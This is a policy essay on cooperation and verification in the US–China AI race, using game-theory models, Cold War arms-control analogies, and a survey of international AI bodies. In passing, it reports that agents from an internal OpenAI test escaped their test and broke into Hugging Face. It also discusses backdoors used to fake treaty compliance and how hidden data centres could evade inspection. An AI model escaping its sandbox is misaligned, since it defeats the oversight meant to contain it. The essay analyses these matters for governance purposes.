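In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the United States would share them. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of 11 October, Reagan proposed a treaty that would commit both countries to eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States to share the benefits of its defences.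 The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the next morning records his argument that the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it, which is much like what Musk said about AI in 2015.

Gorbachev feared that a working shield would let the United States strike first, according to the Nuclear Museum's history of the summit. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, and a shield that can stop 200 warheads. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, because 800 warheads get through. But the side that strikes first might destroy 85 of the other's missiles on the ground, leaving 150 warheads for retaliation, and the shield can stop all of those.

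In this example, honestly sharing the shield would not help. If both sides had one, either could strike first and escape retaliation, so both would have more reason to fire early in a crisis. Reagan's plan would have removed this danger only once the missiles were gone, after years in which both countries had missiles and shields.

Gorbachev also didn't believe the offer. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* relays another newspaper's account that he told Reagan, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us." He also had good reason for doubt because the shield didn't exist yet, so a later president would have had to keep the promise. That president would have been tempted to break it, because Soviet engineers who knew how the shield worked could look for ways to get missiles through it. Gorbachev asked instead that both countries promise to stay for ten years in the treaty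 limiting missile defences, and to keep SDI research in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

A more modest idea from the same talks did succeed. Reagan wanted the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX, an American method of measuring underground nuclear tests, so that each side could check that the other kept to a 150-kiloton limit. Technicians bury a cable near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it, which shows how powerful the explosion was. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two treaties on nuclear testing came into force in 1990. Many of the American and Russian scientists who worked together in the 1990s had first met through this experiment.

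A country can decide whether to share a safety method by comparing what it gains from fewer accidents with what it loses from a stronger rival. Sharing is worthwhile if

Sharing something with a rival benefits the giver if the resulting fall in the chance of an accident, multiplied by the harm the accident would do to the giver, is greater than the harm to the giver from the rival's added strength.

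Suppose an accident with a Soviet nuclear weapon would do the United States 100 units of harm, and locks on those weapons cut its probability from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Sharing the locks reduces the expected harm to the United States by 2 units and does it almost no harm in return, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate. A method that prevented just as many accidents but did the United States 5 units of harm by making Soviet weapons more effective would not be worth sharing. A hostile government would also gain nothing from preventing an accident that could harm only its rival.

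The lock also required much less trust than the shield. Once McNaughton had described it, the Soviet Union could use the idea whatever Washington did next. Gorbachev would have had to make concessions immediately in return for shield technology that might arrive many years later.

### Which AI research passes the test?

Sharing a trained AI model is more like sharing the shield, since the recipient gets something it can use against the giver. Safety research is harder to classify, because it includes both simple precautions and methods that make a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues suggest four questions to ask before rivals cooperate on it:

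- Would the work advance dangerous capabilities for everyone?
- Would it help the rival catch up?
- Would it expose sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid?
- Would it give the rival a way to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in shared software?

They applied these questions to four areas of research. The table gives their ratings of the risk.

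| Area | Advances dangerous capabilities | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

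Protocols are agreed procedures that set out, for example, what counts as an AI incident, who should hear about it, or how a company should decide that a model is too dangerous to release. They are the safest thing for rivals to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main danger is that a country will push for standards that favour its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues think China has sometimes done this, but that such cases are the exception.

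Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computation went into training a model. Like CORRTEX, verification methods can confirm a claim without improving anybody's system. Rivals can also agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. But if they work together on checks built into chips, a country might have to explain how its chips work, and a partner might plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

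Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. Testers need to get the best performance out of a model, and sharing their techniques can help rivals improve their own models. For example, researchers found that models solve many problems better if told to "think step by step", and developers now build this into some products. Tests for dangerous knowledge are risky to share for another reason. To judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers have to know which steps are hard, and they would be unwise to explain that to a rival. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share.

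Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. A rival could use a computing cluster shared for safety research to train a dangerous model, although its partners would have a better chance of noticing than if it trained the model on its own computers. Software for running tests is less sensitive.

The ratings for protocols and verification are low enough that Bucknall and colleagues consider these areas well suited to cooperation between rivals, though they don't rule out the other two. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It uses the example of PALs to argue that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer, but suggests that it may be less risky to avoid technical matters altogether and discuss risk management and incident reports instead.

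Following RAND's advice would certainly leak less, but it may also achieve less. Bucknall and colleagues rated only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later research. Protocols may look safe partly because they transfer little. A laboratory that doesn't know how to test a model for dangerous abilities won't learn how from a rule requiring the test. The case for joint work on verification is stronger, because each side is more likely to trust a measuring tool that it helped to design.

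Standards for protecting model weights may be the closest equivalent to the early PAL. If thieves steal a dangerous Chinese model, Americans are at risk too. A laboratory can also learn how to store weights safely without seeing anyone else's. But by sharing these standards, each government would make it harder for its own spies to steal the other's models. As Katzke and Futerman warn, a lagging state that can't steal the leader's work may turn to force.

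### What scientists and governments already share

Governments have found it easiest to cooperate on summarising published research. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how developers can reduce the risks. The British government started it after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its chair is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024, as did the European Union and the United Nations. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

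Rivals can take part more easily because the report makes no policy recommendations. It gives officials in different countries the same account of the evidence, so they are less likely to mistake an honest disagreement about risk for an excuse to keep racing. But it relies mostly on published work, so neither side can use it to learn what the other is building in secret. The United States also withheld its support from the 2026 edition, while China continued to back it.

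Governments share more sensitive work with a smaller group of partners. In November 2024, the public bodies that test advanced AI formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members at the time were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which set up its own counterpart to these testing bodies in 2025, was not a member.

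The network has mostly produced joint tests. In a pilot exercise in 2024, members tested one of Meta's Llama models with software from Britain and Singapore, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments would need to resolve such differences before accepting one another's tests, because otherwise two institutes could test the same model, reach different conclusions and suspect each other of carelessness. In later exercises, members tested models in about ten languages and then tested AI agents, including for whether they would leak private data or help with fraud. The British and American institutes have also tested some models together before release, starting in 2024 with models including OpenAI's o1.

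This work is a form of evaluation, which countries share more readily with allies than with rivals. Even allies limit what they share. The White House, for example, asked American companies to hold back new models from Britain's AISI. Because Kimi K3's weights are open, British and American testers can examine it without China's help, but Chinese testers can't examine a closed American model without American help.

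Scientists from China and the West meet more freely than their governments do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. In Beijing in 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that year, they recommended joint research on verification. In 2025, researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States, drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research that includes work that competing developers might all want done.

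None of these statements binds a government or a company, and it is hard to show that they have changed what any laboratory does. They do keep experts in touch, which Ding and RAND consider necessary for more serious cooperation later. Companies have also made parallel promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers, most of them Western, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments arranged by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Experts could compare the two sets of promises without revealing anything secret.

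American and Chinese scientists probably share more knowledge through ordinary academic work than through any official programme. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

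Such exchanges extend beyond safety. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers everywhere benefited, including those in both countries who later competed to build the most capable models.

### Does safer AI speed up the race?

Bostrom's case for sharing safety methods is weaker if the methods also make systems more capable, as they often do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Later that year OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT, whose success drew companies and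 governments into the present competition.

If a safety method also makes systems more useful, people may run so many more of them that the total risk rises. Suppose a rival country runs ten powerful systems, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, so it should expect 0.2 accidents a year. A new method halves the chance for each system, but the country soon runs 30 of them because they are more useful, and the expected number rises to 0.3. Sharing the method would reduce expected accidents only if the country ran fewer than 20 systems. The extra systems may also strengthen the rival's army, since generals are more likely to use weapons that reliably do what they want.

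Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument for racing that strengthens this objection. Researchers may need very capable models to study and to use as assistants, because results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher that would help align more powerful systems (make them act as intended). If the most important safety work has to be done on frontier models, rivals can't do it together without showing each other their best systems.

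That is a good reason not to share everything researchers call safety, but it doesn't apply to precautions that leave a system's abilities unchanged. An account of how OpenAI's agents got out of their test and into Hugging Face would help a Chinese laboratory secure its own tests, but it wouldn't make the laboratory's models better at mathematics or war. The United States and China could pass on such warnings through the incident channel they announced in September 2026.

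The reply is most convincing when the rival would run the dangerous system anyway, because risk compensation is then less of a worry. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons in 1962, so learning about locks could not have led it to build its first. Several Chinese and American companies already run AI agents that can break into computers, and better ways to contain those agents would make accidents less likely now.

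## Would rivals keep an agreement to hold back, and how could they check?

The United States and China could exchange warnings about accidents and still race each other. An agreement to hold back would require more of them, and whether they kept it would depend largely on how quickly each could detect cheating by the other.

### What early warning is worth

In the original payoffs, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0, so a state had to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A state that holds back alone gets 0 because it learns of the race too late. If it found out in time, it could restart its own programme and get 2, the same as in mutual racing. Suppose inspections give it a three-in-four chance of finding out in time. Holding back while the other races is then worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25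 × 0 = 1.5.

If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is now worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 2.5*p*, and racing is still worth 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 1.5*p* ≥ 0.5, or *p* ≥ 1/3. Early warning has halved the trust A needs, even if B is no more honest than before.

Inspection also makes cheating less attractive. If the other side catches a cheat in time, both end up in an open race, so racing alone is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.25 rather than 3, and the trust needed falls further, to two ninths. In Katzke and Futerman's account, inspection leaves the payoffs unchanged and instead raises *p*, because each side knows that the other would see it cheat.

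False alarms reverse part of this gain. If they end the agreement half the time, the average payoff from mutual restraint falls to 3, and the trust needed rises from two ninths to two fifths.

Quick detection can also tempt each side to wait for the other. In *Racing to Ruin*'s model, a company that would soon learn that its rival had stopped loses little by continuing until then, and if both companies reason this way, neither stops first. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can therefore make an early stop harder to sustain, until detection becomes fast enough to make it possible again. With very little trust, the companies race until disaster strikes. States could avoid some of the waiting by agreeing to stop on the same date, but they would still need to trust each other to do so.

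### What inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, ranging from those ready for use to those that exist only as ideas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, also covers methods that rely on people. The table draws on both.

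| What to check | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought new chips and where they went | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before tracking began | Trade data usable now; a chip registry needs some engineering |
| Large data centres | Sites with unusual cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Satellite images and inspections usable now |
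| Power use | Large, steady loads | Whether the load is AI or, say, a cryptocurrency mine | Usable now as a rough check |
| Declared training runs | Whether the records match the finished model | Runs that nobody declared, and later changes to the model | Needs research |
| Finished models | What the tested version can do | Models kept from testers, and abilities that testers fail to find | Voluntary tests happen now; proof of which model was tested needs research |
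| Reports by staff | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Usable now, but nobody knows how well it works |

AI chips are easiest to track at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest but leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

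Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as new but not invasive, unlike on-site inspections, which are well established but invasive. It suggests using export controls to try out tools that a wider agreement would need.

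Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. To let inspectors check a declared training run, a developer could save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record the data used in between. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training and compare the results with the saved weights. If the records for 5 per cent of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would find at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. But the inspectors would need computers that both sides trust, and researchers have not yet shown that such a procedure is secure against a determined cheat.

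Another idea is to build counters into the chips themselves. Ansari cites one estimate that developing these chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. If work began at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Devices outside the chips could come sooner, because engineers could attach them to existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, but the design is still schematic. Other papers, such as *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), study electrical measurements.

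Software has recognised AI training from data centres' power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators weren't trying to hide anything. Even that accuracy may be too low. If a country has 1,000 data centres and only one is training a forbidden model, software that misjudges 5 per cent of the compliant sites will flag about 50 of them along with the one breaking the agreement.

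Tests of finished models have a different weakness. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if they don't find one, the testers may just not have tried hard enough. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could measure radiation to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no equivalent measurement of whether a system will cause harm.

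Staff may report violations that no instrument can detect. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent, but if ten know, it is 18 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely in a country that punishes informers. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining several methods. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together miss one in eight. But the methods may not be independent, because a government that can silence its staff can probably also falsify its electricity records.

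Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that if states let inspectors in, physical access can often replace tools that don't exist yet. An agreement to stop is easier to check than an agreement to go slowly, because an inspector inside a data centre can easily see whether the chips are switched off, but not what a running chip is computing.

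### How much could a cheat hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect an inspection system to fail first at finding hidden data centres. Some of the proposals they review would ban training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips would be needed to reach each limit in about ten months, if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its top speed.

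| Limit on training (operations) | Chips needed | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Needs large cooling equipment that usually shows in satellite images |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | Is difficult to hide even with great effort |

A strict limit is thus the hardest to enforce. It may also be the most tempting to break, since a hidden site with 1,000 chips could put its owner ahead if everyone else had stopped at 10²⁴ operations, but would give little advantage in an open race.

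The evidence on satellites comes from a single study. Its software found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. However, the study did not involve governments that disguise their sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that if governments did so, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

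Better algorithms also make cheating easier over time. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, and today it takes 10,000 chips. By mid-2032, the earliest that counters in chips could be widespread, about 220 chips would be enough. A fixed limit would then no longer prevent the danger, and a lower one would be very hard to check.

### Inspections and military secrets

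Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that they weaken the state. A rival could use a list of a country's large data centres to choose targets, and a record of what the centres compute might show which foreign networks the country's hackers have entered. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this conflict between proof and security explains why arms control is so rare. In the trust dilemma, if lost secrets reduce the value of mutual restraint from 4 to less than 2, both sides would rather race.

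Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, would therefore limit a treaty to projects aimed at superintelligence. They expect that such projects would need the largest data centres and that states could keep these separate from the computers that run military AI.

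They admit that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many, so distributed training is not yet a way round a treaty on frontier models.

Engineers hope to ease the conflict with devices that examine secret data and give inspectors only a yes or a no. Each side would have reason to distrust such a device, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides check the hardware before installation.

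### What open release does to a limit

Inspectors can check a limit on training because few sites are large enough to break it. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can skip the large training run, which is the most expensive part of the work. Ansari lists several ways to improve a model without another such run, such as training it a little further, using its answers to train a new model, or giving it more computing time for each answer. Open release lets everyone use these methods, not only the developer.

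One proposal would forbid using more than 10²³ operations to train a finished model further. A hundred H100s could do that much in about a month, in a container that no satellite would pick out. Running a model is even harder to police than further training. Kimi K3 uses 64 chips per copy, so a million chips could run more than 15,000 copies, each in a different building.

An agreement is compatible with open release if a state can meet its obligations before the weights are public, but not if the agreement depends on controlling what happens to the model afterwards.

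| Agreement | Compatible with open release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a set size | Yes, for models below the limit | Inspectors check the training site, though the limit may have to fall as public models improve |
| Dangerous-ability tests before release | Yes | The developer can keep the weights private if the model fails |
| Exchange of safety methods and accident reports | Yes | It doesn't depend on who holds the model |
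| Slower progress by the leading developers | Partly | Published models help countries outside the agreement to catch up |
| Limits on further training | No | Too many small sites could break them |
| Bans on certain users or uses | No | Nobody can watch every copy or cut off its users |
| Duty to withdraw a dangerous model | No | Other people keep their copies |

Governments could allow developers to publish models below an agreed level of danger and require them to keep the rest private. This would preserve most of the benefits of openness, but it would work only if every country able to build the most dangerous models took part.

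### When slowing down is the better choice

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when competitors would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, two companies can change speed whenever they like, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger unless a company gets ahead of safety research, which risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

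A company's profits grow at a rate α when it develops its technology at full speed, and its rival's progress at full speed reduces that growth by β. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full speed. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the companies are. The results then depend on how high that risk is:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they race.** This is the extra growth that two racing companies enjoy over two that keep pace with safety research, and the risk is too small to make them give it up.
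- **Between that and (1 − *g*)α, they may do either.** Both would prefer to slow down together, but a company that slows down alone loses more growth than the added safety is worth.
- **Above (1 − *g*)α, a permanent race is no longer stable.** The leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Suppose α is 40 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The boundaries are then yearly risks of 10 and 20 per cent. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 5 and 10 per cent. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at lower levels of risk because the companies give up less growth while waiting for it.

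Fudenberg and Koh also model companies that can hide their latest work until release, so a cheat can build a lead before its rival responds. With the first set of numbers, and future profits discounted at 30 per cent a year, restraint can hold at a yearly risk of 12 per cent only if companies can hide their work for no more than about 13 months. At 15 per cent, it can hold even if they can hide their work for about three years. Below 10 per cent, the companies would rather race, so restraint fails however quickly cheating is detected.

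Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden models pose no danger until release, which is hard to accept after agents from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. They also assume that companies always know how far safety research has got, but real rivals would argue about that. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government that fears defeat as much as disaster has less reason to slow down than a company that would lose its profits.

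If competitors won't hold back on their own, others can try to change their incentives. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards in a model of a race. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but may lose everything in a disaster, as in the race that Cimpeanu and colleagues later simulated. Safety is better for the group if the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but it prevails without incentives only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, incentives are therefore needed when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent.

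Han and colleagues let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one:

- **Penalties** reduced unsafe development even when they slowed both sides equally. If they stopped an unsafe rival altogether, safety had the advantage throughout the range where incentives were needed. But very efficient penalties also suppressed risk-taking below 33 per cent, where it was good for the group.
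- **Rewards** helped only if they added more speed than they cost. A net gain of half the normal safe speed lowered the 78 per cent boundary to 67 per cent. Rewards didn't suppress useful risk-taking, but developers who gave them lost ground to safe developers who accepted them and gave nothing back.

They conclude that rewards are better when the size of the risk is unknown, and penalties when it is clearly high. Between states, a reward might be access to chips and a penalty a ban on chip sales. But in their model, as in the later simulation, a disaster harms only those who took the risk, so the model understates the case for penalising a country whose accident could harm everyone.

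Copying the rival's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many other games, did not help. By the time a safe developer responded, its unsafe rival already had a large enough lead to win the prize, which is another reason to want early warning.

### Calls to build the tools

Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* quotes his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

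Fudenberg and Koh describe a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI. According to its title, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it.

Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

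The global step is the hardest, but evaluators could help with it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator who reports on unreleased systems shortens the time a company can hide its progress. American companies could reassure one another this way fairly soon. They would reassure China only if its government trusted the evaluators or could send its own. In return, China would have to admit evaluators to its laboratories.

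Critics of a managed slowdown warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Amodei runs one of those companies, so the suspicion is reasonable. A limit on the size of training runs would be less open to this objection than licensing, because it would restrain the largest developers first.

### Does cheating pay too well?

Sceptics doubt that any of these tools would be enough, because they think the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government values winning alone at 4, both sides holding back at 3, and an open race at 2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*, and an open race follows, cheating against an honest rival is worth 2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) = 4 − 2*d*. This is no better than holding back if *d* is at least one half, so even a government that wants to win may keep the agreement if it is sure that its rival will.

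But if winning alone means lasting domination, the government may value it at 10. Cheating is then worth 10 − 8*d*, and inspectors would have to catch seven cheats out of eight. Existing methods can't guarantee that rate against a state that hides its data centres.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is so dangerous that the prize for winning is an illusion, so a state has little reason to cheat unless it expects its rival to cheat. They add that each year both sides keep the agreement gives them more reason to trust each other. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

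This is persuasive if leaders on both sides fear the system itself, but a leader who doesn't fear it will still value the prize at 10. Early warning is valuable partly because it works on leaders whether or not they fear the system.

Checking only works if someone acts on what it finds. The simplest response is for the other states to resume racing, which needs no court or police but comes too late if the cheat is already far ahead. Chip suppliers could stop deliveries, but the cheat would keep the chips it has. Remote off-switches could disable those, but Ansari says they need years of research and doubts that many states would accept them, since whoever held the switch would have power over everyone else's AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a worldwide ban, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre by air strike. Katzke and Futerman think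 the fear of such a conflict may be enough to deter cheating, but removing that fear is one of the agreement's aims.

Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, as already happens to some extent with nuclear inspections. A government would then have to prove only that its rival had turned inspectors away, which is far easier than proving what was happening inside the building.

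## What have governments agreed so far?

Governments have agreed on many things about AI since 2023. In 2026 alone, China founded an international organisation for AI, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on supply chains, and the American and Chinese presidents met three times. No government has taken the more demanding step of agreeing to let a rival's inspectors into its AI laboratories.

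Five tests help show how much each arrangement could calm a race: whether the United States and China both take part, whether it binds them, whether it covers military uses, whether others can check compliance, and whether anyone has used it. The table applies these tests as of late November 2026.

| Arrangement | US and China both in it? | Binding? | Covers military uses? | Can others check compliance? | Used so far? |
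|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Both signed in 2023 and 2026, but not in 2024 or 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, for statements and a joint scientific report |
| UN panel and dialogue | Both are UN members, but the US opposed the panel's appointment | No | No | There are no duties to check | The panel has its members, but its influence is unknown |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Only China | A treaty, with few specific duties | No | No | It held its first meeting in November |
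| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Only the US | Political commitments | Indirectly, through sensitive technology | Partly, through trade records | Ten members signed the declaration in November |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Yes | No | Unclear | Each side can see whether the other calls | The presidents discussed AI, but the channel was not working in mid-November |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Yes, by the American account | No | Yes | No | Outsiders can't tell |

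Of these, only the Shenzhen understanding includes both rivals and clearly covers weapons, and neither government has published it in writing.

### Summits and the United Nations

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed and later took part in the first version of the International AI Safety Report.

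Governments have found it harder to sign the same text since the Bletchley declaration. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. Neither the Bletchley nor the New Delhi text required governments to change anything they were doing, which probably made both easier to sign.

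Governments have discussed weapons at a separate series of conferences on military AI, not at the summits. At the most recent conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles. The United States and China both declined. The United States, unlike China, had endorsed an earlier set in 2024.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, both of which any member state can use. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, and no more than two can be nationals of the same country. They review the evidence on AI without recommending policies. The meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor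 the Dialogue covers military AI.

For 2026, the Assembly asked for a first report from the panel and a summary of the Geneva meeting by its two chairs. Governments don't negotiate the summary line by line, so it is easy to produce, but they can also easily disown it. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. American diplomats said the UN was overreaching. The panel can still do its work because its members don't represent governments, but a government that voted against it can easily ignore its conclusions.

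### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN can give 193 states a place to discuss AI, but it has no chips, cloud capacity or model rights to distribute. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, Anna Sytnik (2026) gives this as the reason for China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is supposed to coordinate standards, train specialists, run joint projects and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it.

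Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, and by 12 August China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states. None of the founding states belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

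António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Any state may join WAICO, and each member, from China to Togo, has one vote on its council. The council tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, so any 13 states could block it.

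Giving each member one vote provides the equal voice that some governments mean by a level playing field. It also gives the United States little reason to join, because the country would have only one vote in a body where most members have closer ties with China.

States can have influence beyond their votes. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The only permanent organs are the council and the secretariat. Sytnik notes that regional balance is considered when choosing the council's chair and the staff, but that there is no fixed rotation. WAICO wants to help set technical standards but has no standing group of independent experts. Who drafts the proposals may therefore matter more than how the council votes on them.

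The rules on money are loose too. Members pay yearly contributions, and the council can also accept gifts from states, companies and individuals, or income from joint projects. The agreement sets no limit on one donor's share, requires no public register of gifts and has no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. If members contributed $10 million a year and a single government or company gave $40 million, votes on the council would still be equal, but the council would depend on one donor for four fifths of its budget.

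The WAICO treaty creates legal obligations for states that ratify it. But these are mostly obligations to cooperate, and it would be hard to prove that a member had cooperated too little. If two members disagree about the treaty, they must consult each other, but neither can force the other into arbitration.

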